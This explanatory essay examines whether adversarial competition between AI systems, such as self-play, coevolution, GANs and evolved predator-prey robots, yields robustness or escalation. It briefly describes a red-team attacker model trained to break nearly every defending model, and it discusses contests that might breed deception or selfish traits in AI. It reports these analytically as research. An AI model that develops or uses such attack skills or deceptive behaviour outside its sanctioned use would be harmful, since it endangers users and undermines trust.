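# Does adversarial competition between AI systems produce robustness or escalation?

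## What adversarial competition is and how a contest can end

AI systems compete adversarially when one system's success is wholly or partly another's failure. Developers first used this kind of competition to build strong players of games such as backgammon and Go. They now also use it to evolve computer programs and to train language models to resist attack. Some people think a system that has survived many opponents will hold up against new ones. Others think each side's gains force the other to become more powerful, and that the contest produces dangerous skills.

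Each view has a supporting example. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved small battle programs against their own predecessors, and later programs did better against 317 human-written opponents that they had not trained against. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that trained against defending models until it could break nearly every model it faced. The company keeps the attacking model separate from its products.

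### Games, coevolution and self-play

The purest form of adversarial competition is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain equals the other's loss. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero whatever strategies they choose. Chess is an example, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Many contests are only partly zero-sum. A defending language model has to resist attacks and also do its user's work, so its payoff is not simply the negative of the attacker's.

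Two methods use such contests for training. In coevolution, two or more populations evolve, and each one's fitness depends on the others. Fitness is success at surviving and reproducing or, in a computer, the score that decides which variants get copied. Self-play trains a system against itself, its past versions or partners that learn alongside it. The two methods overlap, and *MatrixWorld* (2023) classes self-play as a kind of competitive coevolution. In practice they differ mostly in technique. Coevolution usually works by mutation and selection, while self-play usually works by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system by trial, error and reward.

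### Robustness and escalation

Robustness is a system's ability to withstand opponents or attacks it did not meet in training, including the worst that anyone can find. Escalation is a rise, caused by the contest itself, in how powerful or harmful the competitors' abilities are. A contest can produce both. A defender may become more robust because an attacker has grown more dangerous, as happened when OpenAI used its attacker to train GPT‑5.6. A contest can also produce escalation alone, if two competitors grow stronger against each other but both lose to an unusual third opponent.

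"Escalation" covers several things that need to be measured separately. The mildest is greater skill at the contest itself, as when a chess program gets better at chess. Another is general capability, which is skill that carries over to other tasks. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) found a case of this among digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that evolve in a simulated world. Prey that had evolved alongside predators competed for food against prey that had not, in a world without predators. The prey with a history of predators ended in the majority in a median of 23.5 contests out of 30. Wagner and colleagues think these prey had reused parts of their sense-and-flee behaviour to find food.

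A contest can also produce harmful traits, such as deception. These are the hardest outcome to judge, because a game may reward behaviour that only resembles a harmful trait. Bluffing is part of playing poker well, and a program that bluffs is worrying only if it also tends to mislead others outside the game. Participants in the debate often have different outcomes in mind. The writer David Brin's proposal that rival AI systems should check one another relies on skill at catching a rival out, whereas the argument that selection favours selfish AI is about traits.

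### The Red Queen

Biologists met the same problem decades earlier. In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen reported from fossil data that, within a group of related species, a species' chance of extinction stays roughly constant regardless of its age. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, writes the law as N(t) = N₀e^(−δt), where N₀ is the number of species at the start, N(t) is the number left after t million years, and δ is the extinction rate per million years. Half of the species are gone after (ln 2)/δ million years, and the survivors are still as likely to go extinct as before. This is puzzling if adaptation makes species better at surviving, since an older species has had longer to adapt.

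Van Valen's answer was the Red Queen hypothesis. A species' environment consists largely of other species, which also adapt. When a predator gets faster, the prey that survive are faster or better hidden, so the predator loses its advantage and both species have changed without becoming safer. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in place.

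The law of constant extinction has proved controversial, and Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, note that critics have questioned the fossil evidence for it. The idea of perpetual mutual adaptation has fared better, but it does not imply that anything escalates. Brockhurst and colleagues separate three forms:

- In the fluctuating form, parasites track whichever type of host is common, rare types gain an advantage and become common in turn, and the frequencies oscillate. Freshwater snails and their parasitic worms are an example.
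- In the escalatory form, the side with more of some trait wins, so both sides are under pressure to exceed each other. Toxic newts and the garter snakes that eat them are an example.
- In the chase form, victims escape by becoming different, and their exploiters follow them. Crossbills and the pine cones they feed on are an example.

Only the escalatory form matches the popular idea of an arms race, and even then the disadvantages of extreme traits can stop or reverse the escalation.

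### Arms races and their endings

*Arms races between and within species* (Dawkins and Krebs, 1979) gives the standard account of arms races in biology. An adaptation in one lineage changes the selection pressure on another, which then evolves a counter-adaptation, and if this continues in both directions, runaway escalation may result. Under what Dawkins and Krebs call the life-dinner principle, the lineage under stronger selection may out-evolve the other. Hares may out-evolve foxes, for example, because a hare that loses the chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs also thought that arms races between species competing for the same thing were unlikely to matter much, because such competitors tend to diverge instead of escalating. This is a reason not to assume that two AI systems competing for the same customers will behave like an attacker and a defender.

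Dawkins and Krebs listed four ways in which a race can end, and each has a rough counterpart between two learning systems.

| Ending in nature | Counterpart between two learners | Results between the two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One lineage drives the other to extinction | One side wins every contest and learning stops | Near 100% for one side |
| One side reaches an optimum and keeps the other from reaching its own | One side has no better strategy left, and the other can only limit its losses | Steady, usually lopsided |
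| Both reach a mutual local optimum, as with flowers and bees | Neither gains by any small change | Steady |
| No stable end, only a continuing cycle | Both return to strategies they had dropped | Swinging, or level on average |

None of the four guarantees robustness. A mutual local optimum looks most like robustness, because neither side can find a small change that improves its strategy, but an outsider with a very different strategy may beat both.

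Disengagement, the counterpart of extinction, is the loss of any learning signal because one side wins every contest. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain it in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* with the Elo model, the rating system used in chess. A player's probability of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's and α is a positive constant. P rises with the player's rating at a rate of αP(1 − P), which is 0.25α between equals but only about 0.01α for a player who already wins 99% of games. A real improvement by that player barely moves the score, so the learner has almost nothing to learn from. Self-play avoids this particular problem by supplying opponents of about the learner's own strength.

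### Rock-paper-scissors

A learner that trains only against its latest version can cycle endlessly, returning to earlier strategies without improving overall. This can happen even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the learner starts by always playing rock. The best reply is paper, so it switches to paper, then to scissors to beat paper, and then to rock to beat scissors. Each new version beats the previous one every time, but after three rounds of training the learner is back to always playing rock.

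Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that a version which beats its predecessor also beats the versions before that. This holds in a transitive game, where a single rating decides who wins, and it holds approximately in many other games. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one option, loses to one and ties with itself. Every choice scores zero on average against the three options, so switching from one choice to another can't raise the average score.

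Two separate populations can cycle through strategies in the same way. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes predators that use strategy A, which defeats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which defeats A, and the predators respond with D, which defeats C. But B defeats D, so the prey return to B, and A works again. Each switch is an improvement against the current opponent.

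Simione and Nolfi distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current competitors, historical progress is improvement against past ones as well, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents, including those not yet met. An opponent archive, a store of past opponents that new competitors must also face, helps with historical progress. Kumar and colleagues counted a cycle whenever program *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c* and *c* beat *a*. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new program faced up to ten earlier champions than when it faced only the latest one. However, an archive cannot test competitors against strategies that nobody has tried yet.

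### What a 50% win rate hides

Win rates between two learners show little about whether either has improved. Suppose each wins half of their games in January and again in June. Under the Elo model, only the difference between their ratings affects the result, so they would split their games evenly whether both had gained 300 points, both had lost 300, or neither had changed. Two learners that have gone once around the rock-paper-scissors circle can also produce the same record. A rising win rate is hardly more informative, because the opponent may have declined.

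Simione and Nolfi evolved simulated predator and prey robots. In one version of their experiment, the predators' score against contemporary prey fell over 150,000 generations because the prey improved faster, even though the predators also improved a great deal. On a scale where faster captures earn more, the last predators scored about 0.25 against contemporary prey and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000.

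One remedy is to test against held-out opponents, which take no part in training. They provide a fixed standard, but the choice of score matters. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives the example of a strategy A that defeats 499 of 500 opponents and a strategy B that defeats 498. A ranks higher on the count even if B beats A whenever they meet. A strategy can therefore have a good average and a fatal weakness. For a system under attack, the weakness matters more than the average, because an attacker does not pick targets or methods at random.

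Exploitability measures the weakness as the amount a system loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. In a symmetric zero-sum game, where u(π′, π) is the payoff to strategy π′ against strategy π, the exploitability of π is the largest value of u(π′, π) over all possible π′. If a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1 and a loss scores −1, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every time. Playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each has an exploitability of ¼, because the best reply, always playing paper, wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of zero. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

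A strategy with zero exploitability does not necessarily win much. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who randomises evenly only breaks even, on average, against someone who plays rock every time. In any large game, researchers cannot search all possible opponents, so they train or build the strongest attacker they can and report how much it wins. That figure is a lower limit on exploitability, because a better attacker may win more. Testing against held-out opponents is similarly incomplete. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a strategy that looks beaten within a finite group may belong to a cycle whose other members nobody has yet seen.

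### What would count as evidence

At minimum, a robust system should do better against opponents that the developers kept out of training. The evidence is stronger if an attacker that can study the finished system and adapt to it still gains little. The system must also still do its job, since a language model that refuses every request is hard to misuse but has no value. To attribute the improvement to competition, the experimenter needs to compare the system with one that had as much training but no adversary, because more training of any kind may help.

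A claim of escalation needs evidence that an ability rose on a test outside the contest, and that it rose more than it would have without an opponent. Repeated victories over earlier versions and elaborate-looking strategies are not enough. Wagner and colleagues included a control group without predators. In the same digital world, prey that evolved with predators based 9.4% of their actions on sensory information, compared with 5.0% for prey that evolved alone, so the difference can be attributed to the predators. A claim about harmful traits also needs evidence that the deception or aggression appears in situations where the rules of the game do not call for it.

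Some results will support neither robustness nor escalation. If competitors keep beating their predecessors but their scores against held-out opponents stay flat and they do no better on outside tests, the most likely explanation is that they are cycling through the same strategies.

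## Theory and GAN training: why two learners can circle without improving

A learner that always switches to the best reply can cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Most AI systems learn more gradually. Each training step changes a network's weights slightly in the direction that most improves its score. This is called gradient descent if the score is a loss to reduce and gradient ascent if it is a payoff to increase. When two such learners compete in the simplest zero-sum games, they circle the balance point or spiral away from it, which takes only a few lines of algebra to prove. The main practical evidence comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which set two neural networks against each other to produce realistic images.

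### How a GAN works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. The other, the discriminator, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from a set of real images. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Training repeats three steps:

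1. The generator makes a batch of fakes, and the program draws a batch of real images.
2. The program adjusts the discriminator's weights so that real images get higher probabilities and fakes get lower ones.
3. The program adjusts the generator's weights so that its fakes get higher probabilities. The discriminator's gradient supplies the direction, since it shows which small changes to a fake would raise its probability.

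Both networks share one objective:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z is the random input, G(z) is a fake image, D is the discriminator's output and E is an average. Training the discriminator raises V and training the generator lowers it, so the game is zero-sum.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_data/(p_data + p_g), where p_data and p_g are the probabilities of an image among real images and among fakes. An image three times as likely among real images as among fakes gets 0.75. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. The generator therefore does best by reproducing the real distribution, and the discriminator then outputs ½ for every image.

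The proof that competition alone leads to a perfect copy assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and that training can adjust the probability of each image directly. In practice, training adjusts weights, each of which affects many images at once, and Goodfellow and colleagues gave the discriminator only one step for each generator step because that took the least computation. They proved that a good end point exists, but not that practical training reaches it.

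### The game V = xy

Suppose one player chooses a number x to make V = xy small, and another chooses a number y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, because when either number is zero, changing the other leaves V at zero.

The slope of V is y in the x direction and x in the y direction. If both players take a step of size h at the same moment, their new positions are

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

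The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

x′² + y′² = x² − 2hxy + h²y² + y² + 2hxy + h²x² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + h² at every step, wherever the players start. With h = 0.1, it grows 1% per step. After 100 steps, the squared distance has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70, and the distance by a factor of about 1.64. The players circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps.

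The players always move at right angles to the line joining them to the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps they would trace a perfect circle, but each finite step follows the tangent and ends slightly outside the circle. Smaller steps reduce this drift but don't remove it. With a step size of h = 0.1, the players end each lap about 37% further out, and with h = 0.01, about 3%. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) cites an earlier proof that a broad family of learning rules diverges in this way, even with shrinking steps.

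The result changes if the players take turns, with the second responding to the first's new position, so that y′ = y + hx′. Then x² + y² − hxy never changes, so for any h below 2 the players stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium stays between about 0.98 and 1.03. Bailey and colleagues prove a general version for zero-sum games in which each player controls many numbers, and show that the players keep returning close to strategies they have already used.

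The two learners' average strategies do approach the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves that the error of these averages shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. This result is of limited use because the average strategy need not resemble the one in use at any given moment. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation has an even average but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. Averaging is also a poor option for neural networks. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) point out in *Training GANs with Optimism* that a game between two deep networks lacks the convex structure on which the guarantee for averages depends.

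### The smallest GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) describes the Dirac-GAN, in which the generator and the discriminator each have one adjustable number. All the real data sit at the point 0, and the generator puts all its output at a point θ. The discriminator scores each point by multiplying its position by ψ, and a high score means "fake". The objective is L = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)) in the usual version. Near zero f has a slope of ½, so L is approximately ½ψθ plus a constant, which is half of V = xy with ψ and θ as the two variables.

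Suppose θ lies to the right of 0. The discriminator raises its slope ψ, which scores points on the right as more fake, and the generator moves left to lower its score. The slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the same thing happens on the other side. Starting the generator at the correct value, 0, does not help if the slope is not also zero. Changing ψ has no effect on the objective when θ is 0, so nothing flattens the slope, and it pushes the generator away.

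Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous steps move the two learners farther from the equilibrium at any learning rate, unless they start there. In their simulations, alternating steps produced stable orbits.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that the Dirac-GAN, though tiny, is relevant to real GANs. An earlier proof had shown that GAN training converges near equilibrium if the data spread smoothly over the whole space of possible images. They reply that photographs occupy only a thin sliver of that space, as the single point does in the Dirac-GAN, and that nothing stops the discriminator from keeping a steep slope in directions that lead off the sliver. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) reports rotation in GANs trained on handwritten digits and small photographs. It also reports that training often settled at points where the generator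 could still have lowered its loss by moving alone. These points are not even local equilibria, so a GAN can work without reaching the state that the original theory describes.

A gradient penalty stops the rotation in much the same way that friction stops a pendulum. It adds a cost for steepness to the discriminator's objective, which on the Dirac-GAN is (γ/2)ψ². The behaviour near equilibrium then depends on the two numbers

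λ = −γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²),

where an imaginary part means rotation and a negative real part means that disturbances die away. Without a penalty λ = ±i/2, which is pure rotation. Any positive γ makes the real part negative, and at γ = 1 the rotation disappears as well.

With the same penalty on the second player of V = xy and γ below 2, the squared size of the swings changes by a factor of 1 + h² − hγ per step. The finite step adds h² and the penalty subtracts hγ, so the players spiral inwards whenever γ is larger than h.

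Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to GANs of any size. With a penalty on the discriminator's slope at either real or generated images, training converges if the learning rate is small enough, the generator can reproduce the data, certain regularity conditions hold, and training starts close enough to the equilibrium. This convergence is only local, and real GAN training starts from random weights, far from any equilibrium. In practice, the penalty still gave stable training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels, where training without it soon broke down.

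### Losing variety and losing the signal

The breakdown in those experiments was mode collapse, in which a generator's output narrows to a few types that happen to succeed. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned of it in 2014. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) gives a clear example. The real data formed eight clusters in a ring, and an ordinary generator produced points from one cluster at a time. Once the discriminator caught up, the generator moved to another cluster, and it never covered all eight at once. Here mode collapse and cycling were the same event. Each move succeeded against the current discriminator but brought the generator no closer to its real target. When the generator's update accounted for how the discriminator would respond, its output quickly spread over the whole ring.

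A GAN can also stall because the discriminator becomes too good. Let s be the discriminator's raw score for a sample, and let D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) be the probability it assigns to the sample being real. The slope of the generator's objective, log(1 − D), with respect to s is −D. If the discriminator gives a fake a probability of 0.5, the slope has a size of 0.5, but if it gives the fake 0.01, the size is only 0.01. A generator whose fakes are easily detected therefore gets almost no gradient to learn from. This vanishing gradient closely resembles disengagement.

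The discriminator gives the generator a direction for improvement, whereas a game such as chess gives only a win, a draw or a loss. The designer can also amplify this signal. Goodfellow and colleagues did so by training the generator to raise log D, whose slope is 1 − D, or 0.99 for the same obvious fake. But this fails if there is no gradient to amplify. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) summarises a proof by Arjovsky and Bottou that, when real and generated images occupy separate or very thin regions, a perfect discriminator exists whose gradient is zero throughout those regions. They also proved that the amplified objective makes updates highly unstable. One remedy is to add noise to the discriminator's inputs until the two kinds of image overlap. This weakens the discriminator and so keeps the contest close, as self-play does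 by matching a learner with an equal opponent.

Researchers in evolutionary computing had seen these failures long before GANs existed. In *Towards Distributed Coevolutionary GANs*, Al-Dujaili, Schmiedlechner and colleagues (2018) matched mode collapse to what that field calls focusing, and vanishing gradients to loss of gradients. They also borrowed the field's remedy, a population of opponents. In their toy problem, the generator had to find the centres of two overlapping bell curves. They evolved populations of ten by random mutation for 100 generations, and the generators consistently found the true centres. *Lipizzaner* (2018) applied the idea to images by placing GANs on a grid and training each against its neighbours. Small grids overcame mode collapse on digits and faces, and larger ones did better. These data sets were easy by later standards, so the results support diversity as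 a remedy but don't show how far it scales.

### Better update rules

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel and colleagues, 2017) gave the two networks separate learning rates. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can adapt to each change before the next. The paper proved that this method converges to a local equilibrium, and it improved results on four image collections and one text collection. The proof requires that the discriminator would converge if the generator were held fixed. The Dirac-GAN does not meet this condition, because a steeper slope is always better for the discriminator unless θ is exactly 0. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates did not help there.

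Heusel and colleagues also introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), now the usual score for image generators. It compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and lower scores are better. FID does not depend on the current discriminator, so it provides an outside standard for measuring progress, which a win rate does not.

Daskalakis and colleagues used optimistic updates, in which each player assumes its opponent will repeat its last step. On V = xy the first player's rule becomes x′ = x − h(2y − y_previous), where 2y − y_previous is a forecast of the opponent's next position. The players then spiral inwards. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the final position, not only the average, ends up near equilibrium in all games of this bilinear type. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponentially fast convergence, and *Optimistic mirror descent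 in saddle-point problems* (2018) extended convergence to some games that are not bilinear.

The table applies these rules to V = xy, starting from x = 1 and y = 0 with h = 0.1.

| Update rule | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps | Long-run behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simultaneous steps | 1.64 | Spirals outwards |
| Alternating steps | 1.02 | Orbits |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 | Spirals inwards |
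| Simultaneous steps with a penalty of γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | Spirals inwards |

For a more realistic test, Daskalakis and colleagues trained GANs on 40,000 artificial DNA sequences from a known distribution, so they could measure each generator's error exactly. Over 50 runs per method, optimistic training came closest to that distribution. It also gave better scores on small photographs.

Daskalakis and colleagues found that a gradient penalty narrowed the orbits in a simple example but did not remove them. This is consistent with Mescheder and colleagues' result because the two teams used different penalties. The one Daskalakis and colleagues tested pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1, whereas the one that works pulls it towards 0. The discriminator has to be flat at equilibrium, so a penalty that favours a slope of 1 keeps disturbing a generator that has already reached the solution.

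*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines two of these ideas in a system named R3GAN. R3GAN penalises the discriminator's slope on both real and generated images, and it scores each fake relative to a real image. In an ordinary GAN, one boundary may separate all real images from all fakes, and the generator can succeed by moving every fake just across it, which leads to mode collapse. Comparing fakes with individual real images removes that shortcut.

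Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately on a data set with 1,000 kinds of image. With both penalties, a small generator produced all 1,000 kinds under relative scoring and 693 under ordinary scoring. With only the penalty on real images, training diverged under either kind of scoring, although the theory guarantees local convergence in that case. The researchers think the guarantee does not apply because early training is far from equilibrium.

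On a standard set of faces, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading earlier GAN that relied on many special tricks. R3GAN's images were about as varied as those of diffusion models, or slightly less so. Huang and colleagues did not test it on high-resolution ImageNet or large-scale text-to-image generation, so their results show only that GAN training can be stable at moderate scale.

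### GANs in 2026

By then diffusion models had taken over most image generation. A diffusion model learns, without an opponent, to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), this training proved more stable and easier to scale than GAN training, and diffusion models soon passed GANs in quality and variety. *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls mode collapse the central concern with adversarial training.

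GANs kept one advantage, speed. They produce an image in a single pass, while a diffusion model may need hundreds. In Hyun, Lee and Heo's *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026), a GAN reached an FID of 1.56 on ImageNet in one pass. The best multi-step diffusion model in their comparison scored 1.13 but needed 500 network evaluations per image. Other kinds of generator can also work in one pass, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 for one of them.

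Adversarial losses are now more common as one component of a larger system. *Diffusion Image Generation with Explicit Modeling of Data Manifold Geometry* (2026) describes their use in image tokenizers, which compress pictures into codes for other generators. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) uses an adversarial objective to improve models already trained by ordinary methods. Developers also use adversarial training to turn a slow diffusion model into a fast one. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) did this with an adversarial loss alone, and their one-step version of the image model SDXL scored an FID of 11.03, against 19.29 for the original (lower is better).

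### Neither escalation nor robustness

When simultaneous steps send both players of V = xy further and further out, neither becomes more capable, even though each answers the other with a larger move, as in an arms race. An outside opponent who can choose any y from −1 to 1 can win at most |x| against the first player, so that player becomes more exploitable as its swings grow. The growing swings are therefore a sign of instability rather than escalation. Divergence is not inevitable either. The four rules in the table give different results for the same two adversaries with nearly the same goals, so knowing that a contest is zero-sum is not enough to predict whether the competitors will settle, circle or diverge.

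More fundamentally, GANs are also a poor test of escalation because the generator has a fixed target, the real images. Once it matches them, neither side has anything left to gain. An attacker and a defender have no fixed target that would end their competition in this way.

The discriminator is usually discarded after GAN training. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes it as a training device that plays no part in generation. The original theory gives no reason to expect it to be a robust detector of other generators' fakes, because the proof does not constrain its output on images that would come from neither the real data nor its own generator.

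Li and colleagues came close to testing this. Their discriminator received each image through a random mixture of features that stayed fixed throughout training. Under that mixture, real images scored about 5 points higher than fakes on average, and the gap stayed large during training even while image quality was getting worse. Under a new random mixture, the gap fell to about zero. Some drop is unsurprising, since the discriminator was never trained on the new mixture. In a more informative test, Li and colleagues trained fresh, simple classifiers to separate real images from fakes, and these did worse with the old mixture than with a new one. The generator had apparently corrected the flaws that its own discriminator could detect and left others in place.

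Redrawing the mixture every 5,000 steps improved the best FID (lower is better) from 14.54 to 12.08, while two standard fixes for overfitting barely changed it. This is evidence that varied opposition leads to more general improvement than a single fixed opponent, at least for image quality.

### Agents that plan and populations under selection

The players in this theory respond to the current gradient and have no model of each other. Optimistic steps add a little foresight by assuming only that the opponent will carry on as before, and that is enough to turn an orbit into an inward spiral. Agents that plan might therefore circle less than simple gradient learners do. But this foresight depends on a predictable opponent. Daskalakis and colleagues found that optimistic training on DNA worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five, as they had expected, because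 several steps make the opponent's next gradient harder to forecast. The convergence theorems do not cover opponents that plan, which may have good reason to be unpredictable.

The theory carries over more directly to populations under selection. Biologists often model selection with replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Bailey and colleagues cite proofs that in zero-sum games these shares also circle the equilibrium without approaching it. In rock-paper-scissors the product of the three shares never changes, so a population that starts as half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors will never settle at a third each. Circling therefore does not depend on neural networks or on anything specific to GANs. The usual version of this model with separate generations instead of continuous change drifts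 away from equilibrium, as simultaneous gradient steps do.

Both models fix the available strategies in advance. Selection can make rock more or less common but cannot add a fourth option, and a player in the game V = xy can only choose a number. Escalation requires competitors that can develop abilities they did not have at the start, so these models can neither demonstrate escalation nor rule it out.

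## Coevolution experiments with programs and robots

Evolving programs can gain new abilities, so experiments on them can show escalation. Competition succeeded in the best-known early experiment, from 1990. Later contests between simulated predators and prey mostly cycled through the same strategies, and researchers have spent decades working out why and what to do about it.

### Hillis's sorting networks

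A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons. Each comparator compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. Three comparators can sort any three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Short networks are useful in switching circuits and sorting programs. In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) describes how people competed to find the shortest network for 16 inputs. In 1962 Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparators and conjectured that nobody could do better. Others reduced the number to 63 in 1964 and 62 in 1969. Later that year Green found a network with 60, which was still the record when Hillis wrote.

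Hillis tried to evolve a short network on a computer with 65,536 processors, using a population of 65,536 networks with 60 to 120 comparators each. He started each one with the same 32 comparators as most of the best human designs and filled in the rest at random. In each generation the program tested the networks on sample lists, discarded the worse half, and bred the others with mutation and recombination. The networks occupied a grid and mated with near neighbours. After up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, no better than the 1962 design.

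Hillis found two causes. The population settled on a fairly good design that almost any change made worse, and most of the test lists had become so easy that they no longer distinguished good networks from slightly better ones. The three-input network shows how a flaw can escape random tests. Without its last comparator, it fails on only one of the eight possible lists of zeros and ones (1, 1, 0), so a random list exposes the flaw one time in eight. With 16 inputs there are 65,536 such lists, and a flaw may affect very few of them.

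Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists that shared a grid location with a network. The parasite scored a point for every list the network failed to sort, and the network scored for every list it sorted. The best network from these runs had 61 comparators, four fewer than the best network evolved without parasites and one more than Green's.

The parasites helped because they attacked whichever designs were common. Once a flawed design had spread across part of the grid, lists that exposed its flaw scored well there and multiplied, and the design lost its advantage. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites did not, even after tens of thousands. Testing also required less computation, because a few well-targeted lists could replace a large random sample.

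This is good evidence for robustness, but the case is unusually favourable. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, so a researcher can fully test a 16-input network by running it on every list of 16 zeros and ones. The parasites also had little room to escalate, since each could only be a set of lists.

The evidence that competition caused the improvement is weaker. Hillis also tried varying the tests over time and across the grid without evolving them, but reported results only for the evolving tests. Variety alone might explain part of the gain. In *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), Casas criticises the lack of tables and graphs comparing different versions of the algorithm. But the approach did work again on similar problems. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2002)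 reports that another coevolutionary algorithm produced the shortest network then known for 13 inputs, with 45 comparators.

### Predators and prey

Pursuit is a harder test, because there may be no predator that catches every prey. In the mid-1990s Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller evolved simulated pursuers and evaders whose eye placement could also evolve. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, while evaders evolved eyes that faced sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Cliff and Miller reported that good pursuers and good evaders evolved, but that both were rather specialized to their opponents' current strategies.

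Nolfi and Floreano, in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), looked for an arms race between small wheeled robots. They worked mainly in simulation and found similar dynamics when they repeated the basic experiment on real robots. The prey could drive twice as fast as the predator, but its sensors reached only 3 to 4 cm and left gaps at the rear. The predator had a camera with a narrow view. A predator scored 1 if it touched the prey within 500 steps, and otherwise the prey scored 1. Each species had 100 robots, which were tested against the best opponents of the previous ten generations. The top 20 in each species then produced five mutated copies each. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times, for 100 generations each time.

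In every run the robots cycled among the same four kinds of behaviour:

- Predators that chased could catch prey that stayed still near a wall.
- Prey that drove fast around the arena could outrun predators that chased.
- Predators that waited could catch fast prey as they came past.
- Prey that stayed still were safe from predators that waited.

The prey usually changed behaviour first, and the predators then had to adapt. In the best run, the prey took up fast driving at generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and returned to it at generations 58 and 98.

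Nolfi and Floreano suspected that the prey switched strategies because their poor sensors left them little room to improve any one of them. They gave the prey a camera with a 240° view and kept the rest of the procedure the same. Both species then improved over the generations, so the arms race depended on both sides being able to get better by refining their existing strategies. Making the robots compete in five different arenas had a weaker effect, and average performance rose slightly for 20 generations and then stopped rising.

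Coevolution needs selection to act on both sides. *Open-endedness induced through a predator-prey scenario using modular robots* (2023) does not claim coevolution, because predators became more successful but prey did not improve comparably. Prey reproduced if they were near a predator when the predator died, which may have rewarded prey that had merely failed to get away.

### Winning every step and getting worse

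In 1998 Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack called this kind of trap a "mediocre stable state". *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes it as a cycle in which the populations reuse a limited set of solutions. From outside they appear to compete, but they find nothing new and do not improve.

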